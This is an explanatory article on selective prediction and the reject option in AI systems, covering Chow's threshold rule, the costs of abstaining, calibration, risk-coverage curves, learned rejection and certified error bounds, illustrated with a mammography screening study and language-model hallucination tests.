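# Abstention and selective prediction by AI systems when errors are penalised

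## When is it better to withhold an answer than to risk an error?

Abstention means leaving a case unanswered, for instance by replying "I don't know" or passing the case to someone else. In selective prediction, an AI system answers only the cases on which it expects to be right often enough and abstains on the rest. Engineers have worked on this idea since the 1950s, when they were building machines to read printed characters, and they usually call it the "reject option". Doctors, officials, judges and exam candidates who lose marks for mistakes face the same choice. Abstaining on a hard case may help the person who needed the answer, but it may only improve the record of whoever abstained.

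In an example from breast-cancer screening, researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used 41,469 past exams to work out what would have happened if an AI model had read some of them alone. The results appear in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. For each exam, the model produced a score for the probability of cancer and an estimate of the score's uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the score alone determined whether the woman should come back for further tests. When it was high, two radiologists read the exam, as in ordinary practice. The researchers set the cut-offs on half of the exams and tested them on the other half.

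The model gave a 67-year-old woman with an invasive tumour a cancer score of 40, too low for a recall, so a clinic that relied on the model alone would have sent her home. However, the uncertainty estimate for that score was high, so under the mixed scheme the model would have abstained and her exam would have gone to the radiologists, both of whom had marked the breast for recall. The scheme would have missed an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman. Her score was 30 and the uncertainty estimate was low, so no radiologist would have read her exam. At the actual screening, one of the two radiologists had also passed her exam as normal, and she was recalled only after arbitration. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the mixed scheme would have missed because the model's uncertainty estimate was low.

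### The vocabulary

The mammogram model is a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, here "recall" and "normal". A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text, so it can answer a question with almost anything. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong and none abstained. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

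To abstain selectively, a system needs a confidence score, which is any number that ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a model with a predictor, which produces the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the system gives that answer or abstains.

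Coverage is the share of cases that such a system answers, which was 38% in the Dutch study. Selective risk is its error rate on the cases it answers. Suppose a classifier answers all 1,000 cases it is given and gets 100 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 10%. If it instead declines the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, and 70 of the 100 errors were among them, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk falls to 30 in 800, or 3.75%. It also withholds 130 correct answers.

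Those 130 answers are why a low selective risk proves little by itself. A system can lower its error rate simply by answering only the easiest cases. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a system is useless in practice if it nearly always answers but is often wrong, or if it is nearly always right but hardly ever answers. The Dutch scheme avoids both extremes fairly well. On the exams where the model was certain, its score separated cancers from healthy breasts much better than on the rest (an area under the curve of 0.96 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). The scheme spared radiologists from reading 38% of exams and still found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 when two radiologists read everything.

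Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8.

### Reasons for not knowing

In selective prediction, a system abstains because its answer might be wrong. Refusal on grounds of policy or safety is a separate subject, because it does not depend on the chance of error and better knowledge would not change it. A language model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions, for example, may well be able to produce them, but its developers trained it to withhold them.

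An answer can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous. For example, two women's mammograms may look alike in every respect the model measures, though only one of the women has a tumour. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that more training data of the same kind will not help, because the image lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart. They also count cases as ambiguous where the model is too simple for the pattern, such as when it has to use a straight line to separate classes that meet along a curve. More data will not fix that either, although a richer model might.

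Novelty is a different problem, in which the case lies far from anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes such cases as falling in a region with little or no training data. No training set contains every situation. Sensors break, conditions change after the training data is collected, and occasionally an adversary builds an input to mislead the classifier. Ordinary confidence scores often don't reflect novelty, because many classifiers learn only the boundary between the classes. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, such a model contains no information about how common or rare a given input was in training. Its confidence can therefore be high in a region where it had no training examples.

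Kalai and colleagues point to questions that have no answer, or none that anybody could find, such as birthdays that no source lists. They argue that such questions will leave some doubt however capable the system is, so better models and web search will not make abstention unnecessary. But for some questions, "it cannot be determined" is the right answer. In one test item they cite, two people flee the scene of a bombing, and the system must say which of them probably planted the bomb. The answer key marks "unknown" as correct because the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A system that picks "unknown" there has answered the question rather than abstained, and it should get full credit.

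The reason for the uncertainty also determines what would help. Another scan or a biopsy may resolve an ambiguous mammogram. A novel case needs someone who has seen similar cases. Passing an unanswerable question to an expert wastes the expert's time. A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases, so although it is good enough for deciding whether to answer, it is a rather poor guide to what to do next.

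### Chow's rule

The standard account of when to decline goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of characters blurred by worn print or device noise as a statistical decision problem, in which each consequence of the machine's decisions gets a weight in advance and the machine chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections under it.

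The derivation takes a few lines. Let a right answer earn 1 point, let a wrong answer lose L points, and let abstaining earn 0. L is the error penalty. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, whenever

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

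The correctness threshold is t. If L = 3, one error cancels three right answers, and t = 3/4 = 0.75. An answer with p = 0.8 scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points on average, so the system should give it. At p = 0.7 the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the system should abstain. At exactly 0.75, answering and abstaining score the same on average.

The same rule gives a threshold of 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.9 when L = 9. When L = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most tests of language models score answers this way. When there are more than two possible answers, p is the probability of the most likely one. A classifier that assigns 40%, 35% and 25% to three classes has p = 0.4 and should abstain even at L = 1. Engineers often state the rule as a maximum chance of error instead, which would be 0.25 at L = 3.

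If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate while declining fewer cases. However, a high penalty makes the system withhold many correct answers to avoid a few errors. At L = 3, it declines answers that have a 74% chance of being right, so most of what it withholds near the threshold is correct. Whether this trade is sensible depends entirely on whether an error really is three times as bad as a correct answer is good.

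The same reasoning explains Chow's 1970 result that one can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rate. Suppose a developer raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76 and the system declines another 2% of all cases. Each of those cases had about a one-in-four chance of error, so the share of all cases with a wrong answer drops by about half a percentage point, and the share with a right answer by about one and a half. Adding up such steps gives the whole curve of errors against rejections, without anyone checking the answers. These calculations hold only if the probabilities are right.

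### Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors, or by scoring errors as zero and giving part of a point for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that an error penalty of L creates the same incentives as a reward of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining.

With L = 3, the reward scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and dividing by 0.25 then gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores under the penalty scheme. In general, a score s on the reward scheme becomes (s − t)/(1 − t) on the penalty scheme, where t is the reward for abstaining. The schemes differ only in zero point and scale. The same conversion applies to every system's average score, so both schemes rank systems in the same order, and the best choice on each question is the same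 under both.

Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in their experiments because its incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing raises the expected score only when one is more than 75% likely to be right. A 3-point penalty for wrong answers sets the same threshold, but finding it takes some algebra. Although the two versions are equivalent in expected score, exam candidates might still react differently to losing points than to forgoing them.

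### When declining has a cost too

Outside a test, abstaining usually has drawbacks, which the discussion so far has left out. In the Dutch scheme, each uncertain exam takes up two radiologists' time. When a machine rejects a blurred character, a clerk has to read it, and a patient whose question goes unanswered still has the symptom they asked about.

Let abstaining lose c points. The system should now answer when p(1 + L) − L is greater than −c, which moves the threshold to

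t = (L − c) / (1 + L)

With penalties of L = 3 for a wrong answer and c = 1 for declining, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. An answer that is 60% likely to be right is now worth giving, although the system should have withheld it when declining was free. Answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, compared with −1 for declining. Once c reaches L, the threshold is 0 and declining is never the better choice, because its penalty is at least as large as the penalty for a wrong answer.

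| Error penalty L | Threshold at c = 0 | at c = 0.5 | at c = 1 | at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | always answer | always answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 | always answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The formula also covers the scheme that rewards abstaining, because a reward is a negative cost. With L = 0 and c = −0.75, the threshold is again 0.75.

Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, states that a reject option makes sense only if an error carries a greater loss than a rejection, and a rejection a greater loss than a correct reading, which counts as zero. On a scale where a correct answer earns one point, the abstention penalty c must therefore lie between −1 and the error penalty L. At c = −1, abstaining would earn as much as answering correctly, so a system could get a perfect score by never answering.

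Kalai and colleagues observe that OpenAI's published specification for the behaviour of its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every confidence threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with that ranking. Choosing a particular threshold requires putting numbers on the harms, and these vary with the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym, for example, does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, discuss alternatives that don't require a numerical penalty for abstaining. For example, a developer can fix an acceptable selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) and then answer as many cases as possible within that limit. The developer still has to judge harm when choosing the acceptable error rate.

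The threshold also depends on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose a service's operator suffers from errors, through complaints, lawsuits or poor statistics, but loses nothing when it turns a case away. For the operator, L = 3 and c = 0, so the threshold is 0.75. Users suffer just as much from errors, but they also lose 2 points when they are turned away, so their threshold is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. When p lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the operator does best to decline, but the user would be better off with an answer. Declining such a case because the operator would bear the loss from an error is avoidance. The operator's arithmetic is correct, but it omits the user's loss from being turned away. The gap between the two thresholds is c/(1 + L), where c is that omitted loss, so the problem is worst where people badly need some answer.

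### When the stated confidence is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that p is known, but real systems can only estimate it, and errors in the estimate quickly lead to losses. Suppose a system reports 0.8 confidence on each of a batch of questions but is right on only 60% of them. At L = 3, the reported confidence is above the threshold, so the system answers, with an expected gain of 0.2 per question based on that confidence. Its actual average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining.

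Too little confidence also does harm, but it is harder to see because declined questions add no errors to the record. A system that reports 0.7 confidence when it is right 90% of the time declines the whole batch and forgoes 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points a question. This is over-abstention, declining questions that the system would have answered well enough.

Overconfidence seems to be the more common fault. Sarah Verboom of the Dutch mammography team says the team added a separate uncertainty estimate because deep neural networks "tend to be overconfident in their predictions", so the cancer score alone was a poor guide to its own reliability. Kalai and colleagues asked four of the leading language models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring stated in the prompt. At L = 3 and at L = 9, all four scored below zero, worse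 than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, also report that models attempt problems they cannot solve. In the smaller open models they tested, instructions in the prompt were not enough to produce reliable self-assessment.

Calibration alone does not solve the problem, as an example from weather forecasting shows. Kalai and colleagues take the example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who requires that it rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Someone who forecasts 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days meets this requirement but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A question-answering system like that would report the same confidence for every question, so any confidence threshold would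 make it answer everything or nothing.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to declare before each mathematics problem whether it would solve the problem itself or hand it to a stronger system. After one form of training, it chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve (counting a problem as solvable if one of five attempts succeeded). But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, because it kept some problems it could not solve and handed over some that it could. A model that kept every problem would have chosen correctly more often, on 81.8% of them.

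Abstention therefore depends more on whether a system's confidence ranks its answers correctly than on whether the confidence figures are accurate. If the figures are too high but the order is right, the cut-off can easily be moved to the reported figure at which the system is actually right 75% of the time, perhaps 0.95. If the order is wrong, no cut-off will help much. A separate threshold for each class can help in cases between these two, such as when a classifier is overconfident about one type of land cover and underconfident about another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, proposes this approach and shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

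### When some errors are worse than others

Using a single penalty L for every error treats all errors as equally bad. In cancer screening, a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless recall, so the decision whether to answer has to depend on the probability of each outcome, not just the probability of being right.

Let q be the probability that a woman has cancer. Suppose a correct decision carries no penalty, a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed cancer 20, and a referral to the radiologists 0.5. These figures are invented, but their proportions are not unreasonable. The expected penalty is 20q for clearing her, 1 − q for recalling her, and 0.5 for referring her. Clearing her has the lowest expected penalty when q is below 2.5%, recalling her when q is above 50%, and referring her in between. At q = 10%, the most likely diagnosis is "normal", with a 90% chance of being right,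 and a rule based only on that chance might well clear her. But the expected penalties are 2 for clearing her, 0.9 for recalling her, and 0.5 for referring her, so the system should withhold a diagnosis and refer her. If the penalty for a missed cancer were the same as for a false alarm, clearing her would be the best choice, with an expected penalty of 0.1.

Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, study this generalised version of Chow's model, in which false positives, false negatives and abstentions each have their own cost, and the cost of abstaining may depend on the truth (leaving a sick woman waiting is worse than leaving a healthy one waiting). They prove that for yes-or-no questions the cases to decline still form a single interval of probabilities. If q is the probability that the answer is yes, the expected cost of the best available answer, plotted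 against q, is a curve that never bends upwards, while the expected cost of abstaining is a straight line. Abstaining is better where the curve lies above the line, which can happen over only one interval.

They also show that a developer need not know the penalties in advance. A single predictor can serve for a whole family of penalty schemes, and the developer can calculate the abstention interval for each one afterwards. A hospital that came to regard missed cancers as twice as serious could then move its cut-offs without training a new model. The proof requires a demanding form of calibration, which must hold within many overlapping subsets as well as on average across all cases.

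## How does a classifier choose which cases to leave out?

To apply Chow's rule, a classifier needs a confidence score to stand in for the true probability of being right. Developers can compute the score from a trained classifier's outputs, or they can train a rejection rule together with the classifier.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the field "selective classification" and described its central problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. They analysed noise-free problems, in which at least one of the available classifiers makes no errors. A system can avoid every error there by answering only where all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. Real data contain ambiguous cases and wrong labels, so this rule is now mostly of historical interest, but disagreement between classifiers remains one of the best signs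 that an answer is doubtful.

### Scoring the answers of a trained classifier

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability. A neural network produces a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the network picks the first class with a score of 0.84. With a cut-off at 0.8 the system gives this answer, and with a cut-off at 0.9 it abstains. The network doesn't change, so a developer can add the rule to a model already in use. Geifman and El-Yaniv added such a rule to trained deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using a labelled sample to choose a cut-off for a target error rate.

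If the highest class probability equals the true chance of being right on every case, no other score ranks the answers better. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives its version of this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about telling two groups apart, in this case right and wrong answers. The best ranking orders cases by how typical they are of right answers relative to wrong ones. Real class probabilities only approximate this ranking. The paper treats another popular score, the gap between the two highest logits (2 in the example above), as a different approximation.

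Some training choices make the approximation worse. In label smoothing, the training target for a picture of a cat might be 90% "cat", with the other 10% spread evenly over all the classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) traces the damage to the effect of smoothing on the highest logit. With 100 classes and 10% smoothing, this logit gets a downward push of 0.099 when the answer is right and an upward push of 0.001 when it is wrong, so right answers lose some of their lead over wrong ones. The paper's remedy is to rescale each case's logits by their overall size before ranking the answers, which needs no retraining.

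An ensemble usually works better. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If five networks each give "tumour" a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9. If three give it 0.95 and two give it 0.1, the average is only 0.61, and the case moves down the ranking. Five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. *Selective classification via training dynamics*, a method that *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) builds on, trains only one network and saves copies of it during training. It gives a lower score to cases on which the saved copies disagreed with the final answer.

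Distance from the training data helps identify novel cases, which class probabilities often fail to flag. The developer measures how far a new case lies from its nearest training examples, usually using the features that the network computes internally. However, distance is a poor guide to ambiguity, because a mammogram that could come from a woman with or without cancer may closely resemble many training examples.

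Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, use neighbours differently, for tasks such as writing captions, where there is no fixed list of classes and so no class probability to threshold. A separate model checks the caption against the picture, on the assumption that it is unlikely to share the first model's mistake. Comparing the caption with the picture directly worked rather poorly, because equally good captions could get quite different similarity scores. Sarkar and colleagues therefore look up similar pictures in a reference collection, average the separate model's representations of their captions, and compare the new caption with that average. They also check whether the caption fits better than plausible wrong ones. This beat the direct comparison on captioning, matching pictures to text and fine-grained classification, without any further training.

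### The risk-coverage curve

To compare scores, researchers sort a classifier's answers from most to least confident and move the cut-off down the list. At each position they record the coverage and the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

In this example, the answers ranked 6, 9 and 10 out of ten are wrong. The last column of the table shows the best possible order of the same answers, with all three errors at the bottom.

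| Answers given | Answer just added | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A developer who can tolerate a risk of 13% can answer 80% of the cases, while one who can tolerate only 10% can answer just 50%. Franc and colleagues also describe the opposite goal, where the developer sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest risk. This suits a clinic whose radiologists have time for only a fifth of the exams, so the classifier must answer the other 80%. With this ranking, the clinic would have to accept a risk of 12.5%.

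The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. For a finite list, it is roughly the average of the selective risks after each answer. Here that average is 0.096, compared with 0.065 for the best order and an expected 0.30 for a random one. The excess area, 0.031, comes entirely from the wrong answer at rank 6.

The area alone doesn't show which of two classifiers is better at abstaining. A classifier that gets only 10% of its answers wrong but ranks them at random has an expected area of 0.10, about the same as the classifier above, which makes three times as many errors but ranks its answers well. The area is also very sensitive to errors at the top of the list. If the wrong answer at rank 6 moved to rank 1, the area would jump to 0.32, slightly worse than a random order, even though the other two errors would still be at the bottom. Such confident errors do occur.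 Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, warn that a selective model can be more accurate on average and still let through wrong predictions with high confidence.

One proposed correction subtracts the area for the best order, which removes much of the advantage of a more accurate classifier. Another measure counts how often the right answer ranks higher among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which is 19 of the 21 pairs in the example. A third multiplies the risk by the coverage, so a single error at the top counts for less. These measures can disagree about which system is better, so a claim that one method "abstains better" depends partly on the measure.

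### Recalibration and ranking

Suppose the ten answers came with these confidence scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80

The average is 0.93, but only 70% of the answers are right, so the classifier is badly overconfident. Recalibration might replace the scores with these:

0.95, 0.92, 0.89, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40, 0.27

The average is now 0.70, as it should be. But the order is the same, so the five most confident answers are the same, the error is still at rank 6, and the risk-coverage curve is unchanged.

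Recalibration changes how many of the ranked cases the system answers. With an error penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 0.75. All ten original scores exceed this threshold, so the system answers every case and earns 7 − 3 × 3 = −2 points. After recalibration it answers only the top five and earns 5 points, the most that any cut-off can earn with this ranking. A higher total requires a different ranking. If the score placed the wrong answer at rank 6 below the right answers at ranks 7 and 8, the system could give all seven right answers and no wrong ones, for 7 points.

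Some recalibration methods do change the order, though not always for the better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against histogram binning, which sorts the scores into a few ranges and gives every answer in a range the same value. If the top eight answers above fell into one bin, a system aiming for 50% coverage would have to pick five of them at random, and its expected risk would rise from 0 to 12.5%.

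Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all the logits by the same number. This never changes how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot compare a case with logits −2, −3 and −3 to one with logits 0, −0.1 and −3. Their highest class probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling, but 0.411 and 0.428 after division by 3, so the second case now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because a pair changes places only at isolated temperatures. That reason seems insufficient, since the pair in their example stays swapped at every higher temperature. Better evidence comes from their experiments, in which temperature scaling left the ranking about as good as before.

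### Learning when to reject

If a classifier's scores rank its answers badly, one option is to train it to reject. Bartlett and Wegkamp did this in 2008 for yes-or-no questions. Their classifier produces a number, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and rejects cases where the number is close to zero. The total loss, counting 1 for each error and a smaller amount d for each rejection, is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a case crosses a boundary. Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced it with a convex function, which has no false minima to get stuck in and rises more steeply on the wrong side of zero. At d = 0.2 the steep part has a slope of 4, which is also the error penalty that gives Chow's threshold of 0.8.

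In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri separated the rejection rule from the classifier. One function gives the answer, another determines whether to release it, and the two are trained together. They separated them because a simple classifier's score can predict its errors poorly. For example, if the classifier must divide the cases with a straight line, the ambiguous ones may lie far from the line, where its score is high. A separate function can still learn to reject that region.

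Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to deep networks in 2019 with SelectiveNet. The network has a shared body and three outputs. One output gives the answer, a second gives a number g between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept), and an auxiliary output also answers every case but is used only in training. For m training cases, the network minimises

α × [R + λ × max(0, C − φ)²] + (1 − α) × A

where

φ = (g₁ + … + gₘ) / m is the coverage,

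R = (g₁ℓ₁ + … + gₘℓₘ) / (g₁ + … + gₘ) is the average loss on the accepted cases, with ℓ the loss on each case,

C is the coverage that the developer wants,

A is the auxiliary output's average loss over all the cases,

and λ and α are weights, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set to 32 and 0.5.

Suppose four training cases have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If the network accepts them all, R is 0.65. If it rejects the last one, R falls to 0.2 and coverage falls to 75%. With a target of 75% there is no penalty, so rejecting the last case is better. With a target of 90%, the penalty for rejecting it is 32 × 0.15² = 0.72, which brings the bracket to 0.92. That is higher than 0.65, so accepting all four is better. The auxiliary output is there because the network could otherwise settle on a set of easy cases early in training and learn little from the rest.

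SelectiveNet must be trained separately for each target coverage. Deep Gamblers (2019) and Self-Adaptive Training (2020) avoided this by adding "abstain" as an extra class, so one trained network could be used at any coverage. All three papers reported better results than selecting cases by an ordinary network's highest class probability.

### Better rejection or better answers?

In 2023, Feng and colleagues questioned where the gains from learned rejection methods came from. They took networks trained with these methods, ignored the part meant to choose which cases to reject, and ranked the answers by the highest class probability instead. The results improved at all coverages and on all the datasets they tested. The special training had evidently produced a stronger classifier, but the learned rejection rule worked less well than ranking by class probability. Earlier comparisons had changed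 the training and the rejection rule together, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

Feng's result is compatible with the argument of Cortes and colleagues, which was about classifiers too simple for the pattern in the data. A deep network can fit much more complex patterns, and its class probabilities seem to contain most of what a jointly trained rejection rule would learn. Anyone who proposes a separate rejection output for a deep network now has to show that it improves on using those probabilities.

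*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* keeps the approach of scoring a trained classifier but replaces the softmax probabilities that Feng and colleagues used with scores based on margins between the raw logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the softmax probabilities and can change which cases the system rejects, as in the temperature example above. In that example, the gaps between the top two logits are 1 and 0.1, so the first case ranks higher at any scale.

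The same question also arises with language models, which developers can train to say "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the usual scores aren't enough to answer it. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower hallucination rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second model might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5%. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage and measure how much of any reduction in risk comes from giving better answers and how much from withholding answers that would have been wrong.

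One study tested a method that trains a model with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions the trained model declined, 84.3% were ones the original model would have got wrong. When a simple probability score was used to choose which questions the original model declined, the figure was only 59.5%, but it rose to 84.6% with a stronger score based on whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The trained model's remaining advantage came from answering better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only for accuracy and added a separate confidence score afterwards. Its risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained to abstain, but it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two are close. The separate score is more practical, though, because the developer can change the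 coverage by moving the cut-off.

### The gap between real and ideal classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot study how far a selective classifier's ordering of cases falls short of the best possible one, and why. If a classifier gets a fraction a of all cases right, the best order gives 100% accuracy up to coverage a. At higher coverage, its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. They define the selective-classification gap as this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the ten-answer example, the gap is 16.7 percentage points at 60% coverage, 14.3 points at 70%, and zero at the other levels.

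They trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the cases themselves, which makes even the best classifier wrong on some of the ambiguous ones.
- A classifier too simple for the problem, which gets cases wrong that a better one would get right.
- Ranking error, where the score puts answers with a lower chance of being right above answers with a higher one.
- Sampling error from a limited test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
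- Imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the cases the system meets in use.

Rabanser and Papernot claim that the gap is no larger than the sum of the five terms. As printed, this bound fails in a simple case. Suppose a classifier always answers "yes" to questions on which "yes" has a 10% chance of being right. At 10% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 0.9. The noise term is 0.1 and the ranking term is zero. The term for an overly simple classifier is also zero, because its formula compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the answer is "yes", and both are 10%. Measuring that term against the best possible classifier instead gives 0.8, which repairs the bound. The terms still overlap, because a badly ranked ambiguous case adds to both the noise and the ranking error, so the five sources are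 a useful checklist but don't divide the gap into separate shares.

The experiments are better evidence for the checklist than the formula is. On an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the gap from the ideal widened as Rabanser and Papernot added noise, and narrowed when they replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network. Larger networks also came closer to the ideal on photographs of everyday objects and of cars. Among language models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had an excess area of 0.082 on a broad multiple-choice test, against 0.107 for the 4-billion version. The smaller model's excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. But Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also included questions that were hard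 rather than noisy.

They then compared four approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using networks of three sizes. Temperature scaling made the stated confidence more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training narrowed it slightly, and ensembles of five networks narrowed it most. This fits the ten-answer example, since only the last two approaches reorder the answers much.

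Rabanser and Papernot also tested how much a better score could still add. They trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, which answers would be wrong. On an easier set of pictures with ten classes, it had hardly any advantage over the classifier's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-100, its advantage was considerable over ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but very small over Self-Adaptive Training or ensembles. On the car photographs, its advantage was small only over ensembles. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that the classifier's own scores beat a learned rejection rule. The training data may explain the difference. Rabanser and Papernot trained their second network on examples the classifier had not been trained on, whereas SelectiveNet learns to reject and classify on the same examples. A large network eventually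 makes few errors on those examples, which leaves little for the rejection rule to learn from.

None of these scores protects a system from changes in the data. When Rabanser and Papernot blurred the test images or added noise, snow or fog, the gap grew with the severity of the damage. It also grew when they tested a cancer-detection model on tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data. The classifier was confidently wrong on some of the new cases, so a cut-off chosen on the old ones no longer excluded them.

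## Can the error rate on the answered cases be guaranteed?

A developer can guarantee an error rate on the answered cases, provided that future cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave such a guarantee for deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In their method, the user sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. They certified a 2% error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, and the network still answered almost 60% of the test pictures. An answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, the network answered 26% of the pictures at the same target.

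### Certifying a cut-off

The developer needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier. For each candidate cut-off, the developer counts how many of these cases the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong.

Suppose a cut-off accepts 300 cases, 6 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the sample may have been lucky. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 300 would still contain six errors or fewer about one time in five. The developer therefore looks for the rate b at which so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

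P(6 or fewer errors in 300 answers, if the true rate is b) = 0.05

The solution is b = 3.9%, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This cut-off passes if the target is 5% but fails if it is 3%. The developer keeps the passing cut-off with the largest coverage.

A simpler formula, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln 20 / 600) to the observed rate and gives a bound of 9.1%, so the same cut-off would fail a 5% target. Strict targets need a lot of data under either formula. Even with no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below 5% only after 59 accepted cases, and below 1% only after 299.

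### Trying many cut-offs

The 5% chance of a mistake applies to a single cut-off chosen in advance. If a developer tries 100 cut-offs that are all slightly too permissive, each has a small chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes can be well above 5%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs tried. With 100 cut-offs, each must pass at 99.95% confidence, and the bound for 6 errors in 300 rises from 3.9% to 6.2%.

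Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of attempts with a binary search, which halves the range of possible cut-offs at each step. With 5,000 calibration cases the search takes 13 steps, and at 95% confidence the bound in the example would be 5.3%. Their proof treats the 13 cut-offs as fixed, although in a binary search each one depends on the earlier results.

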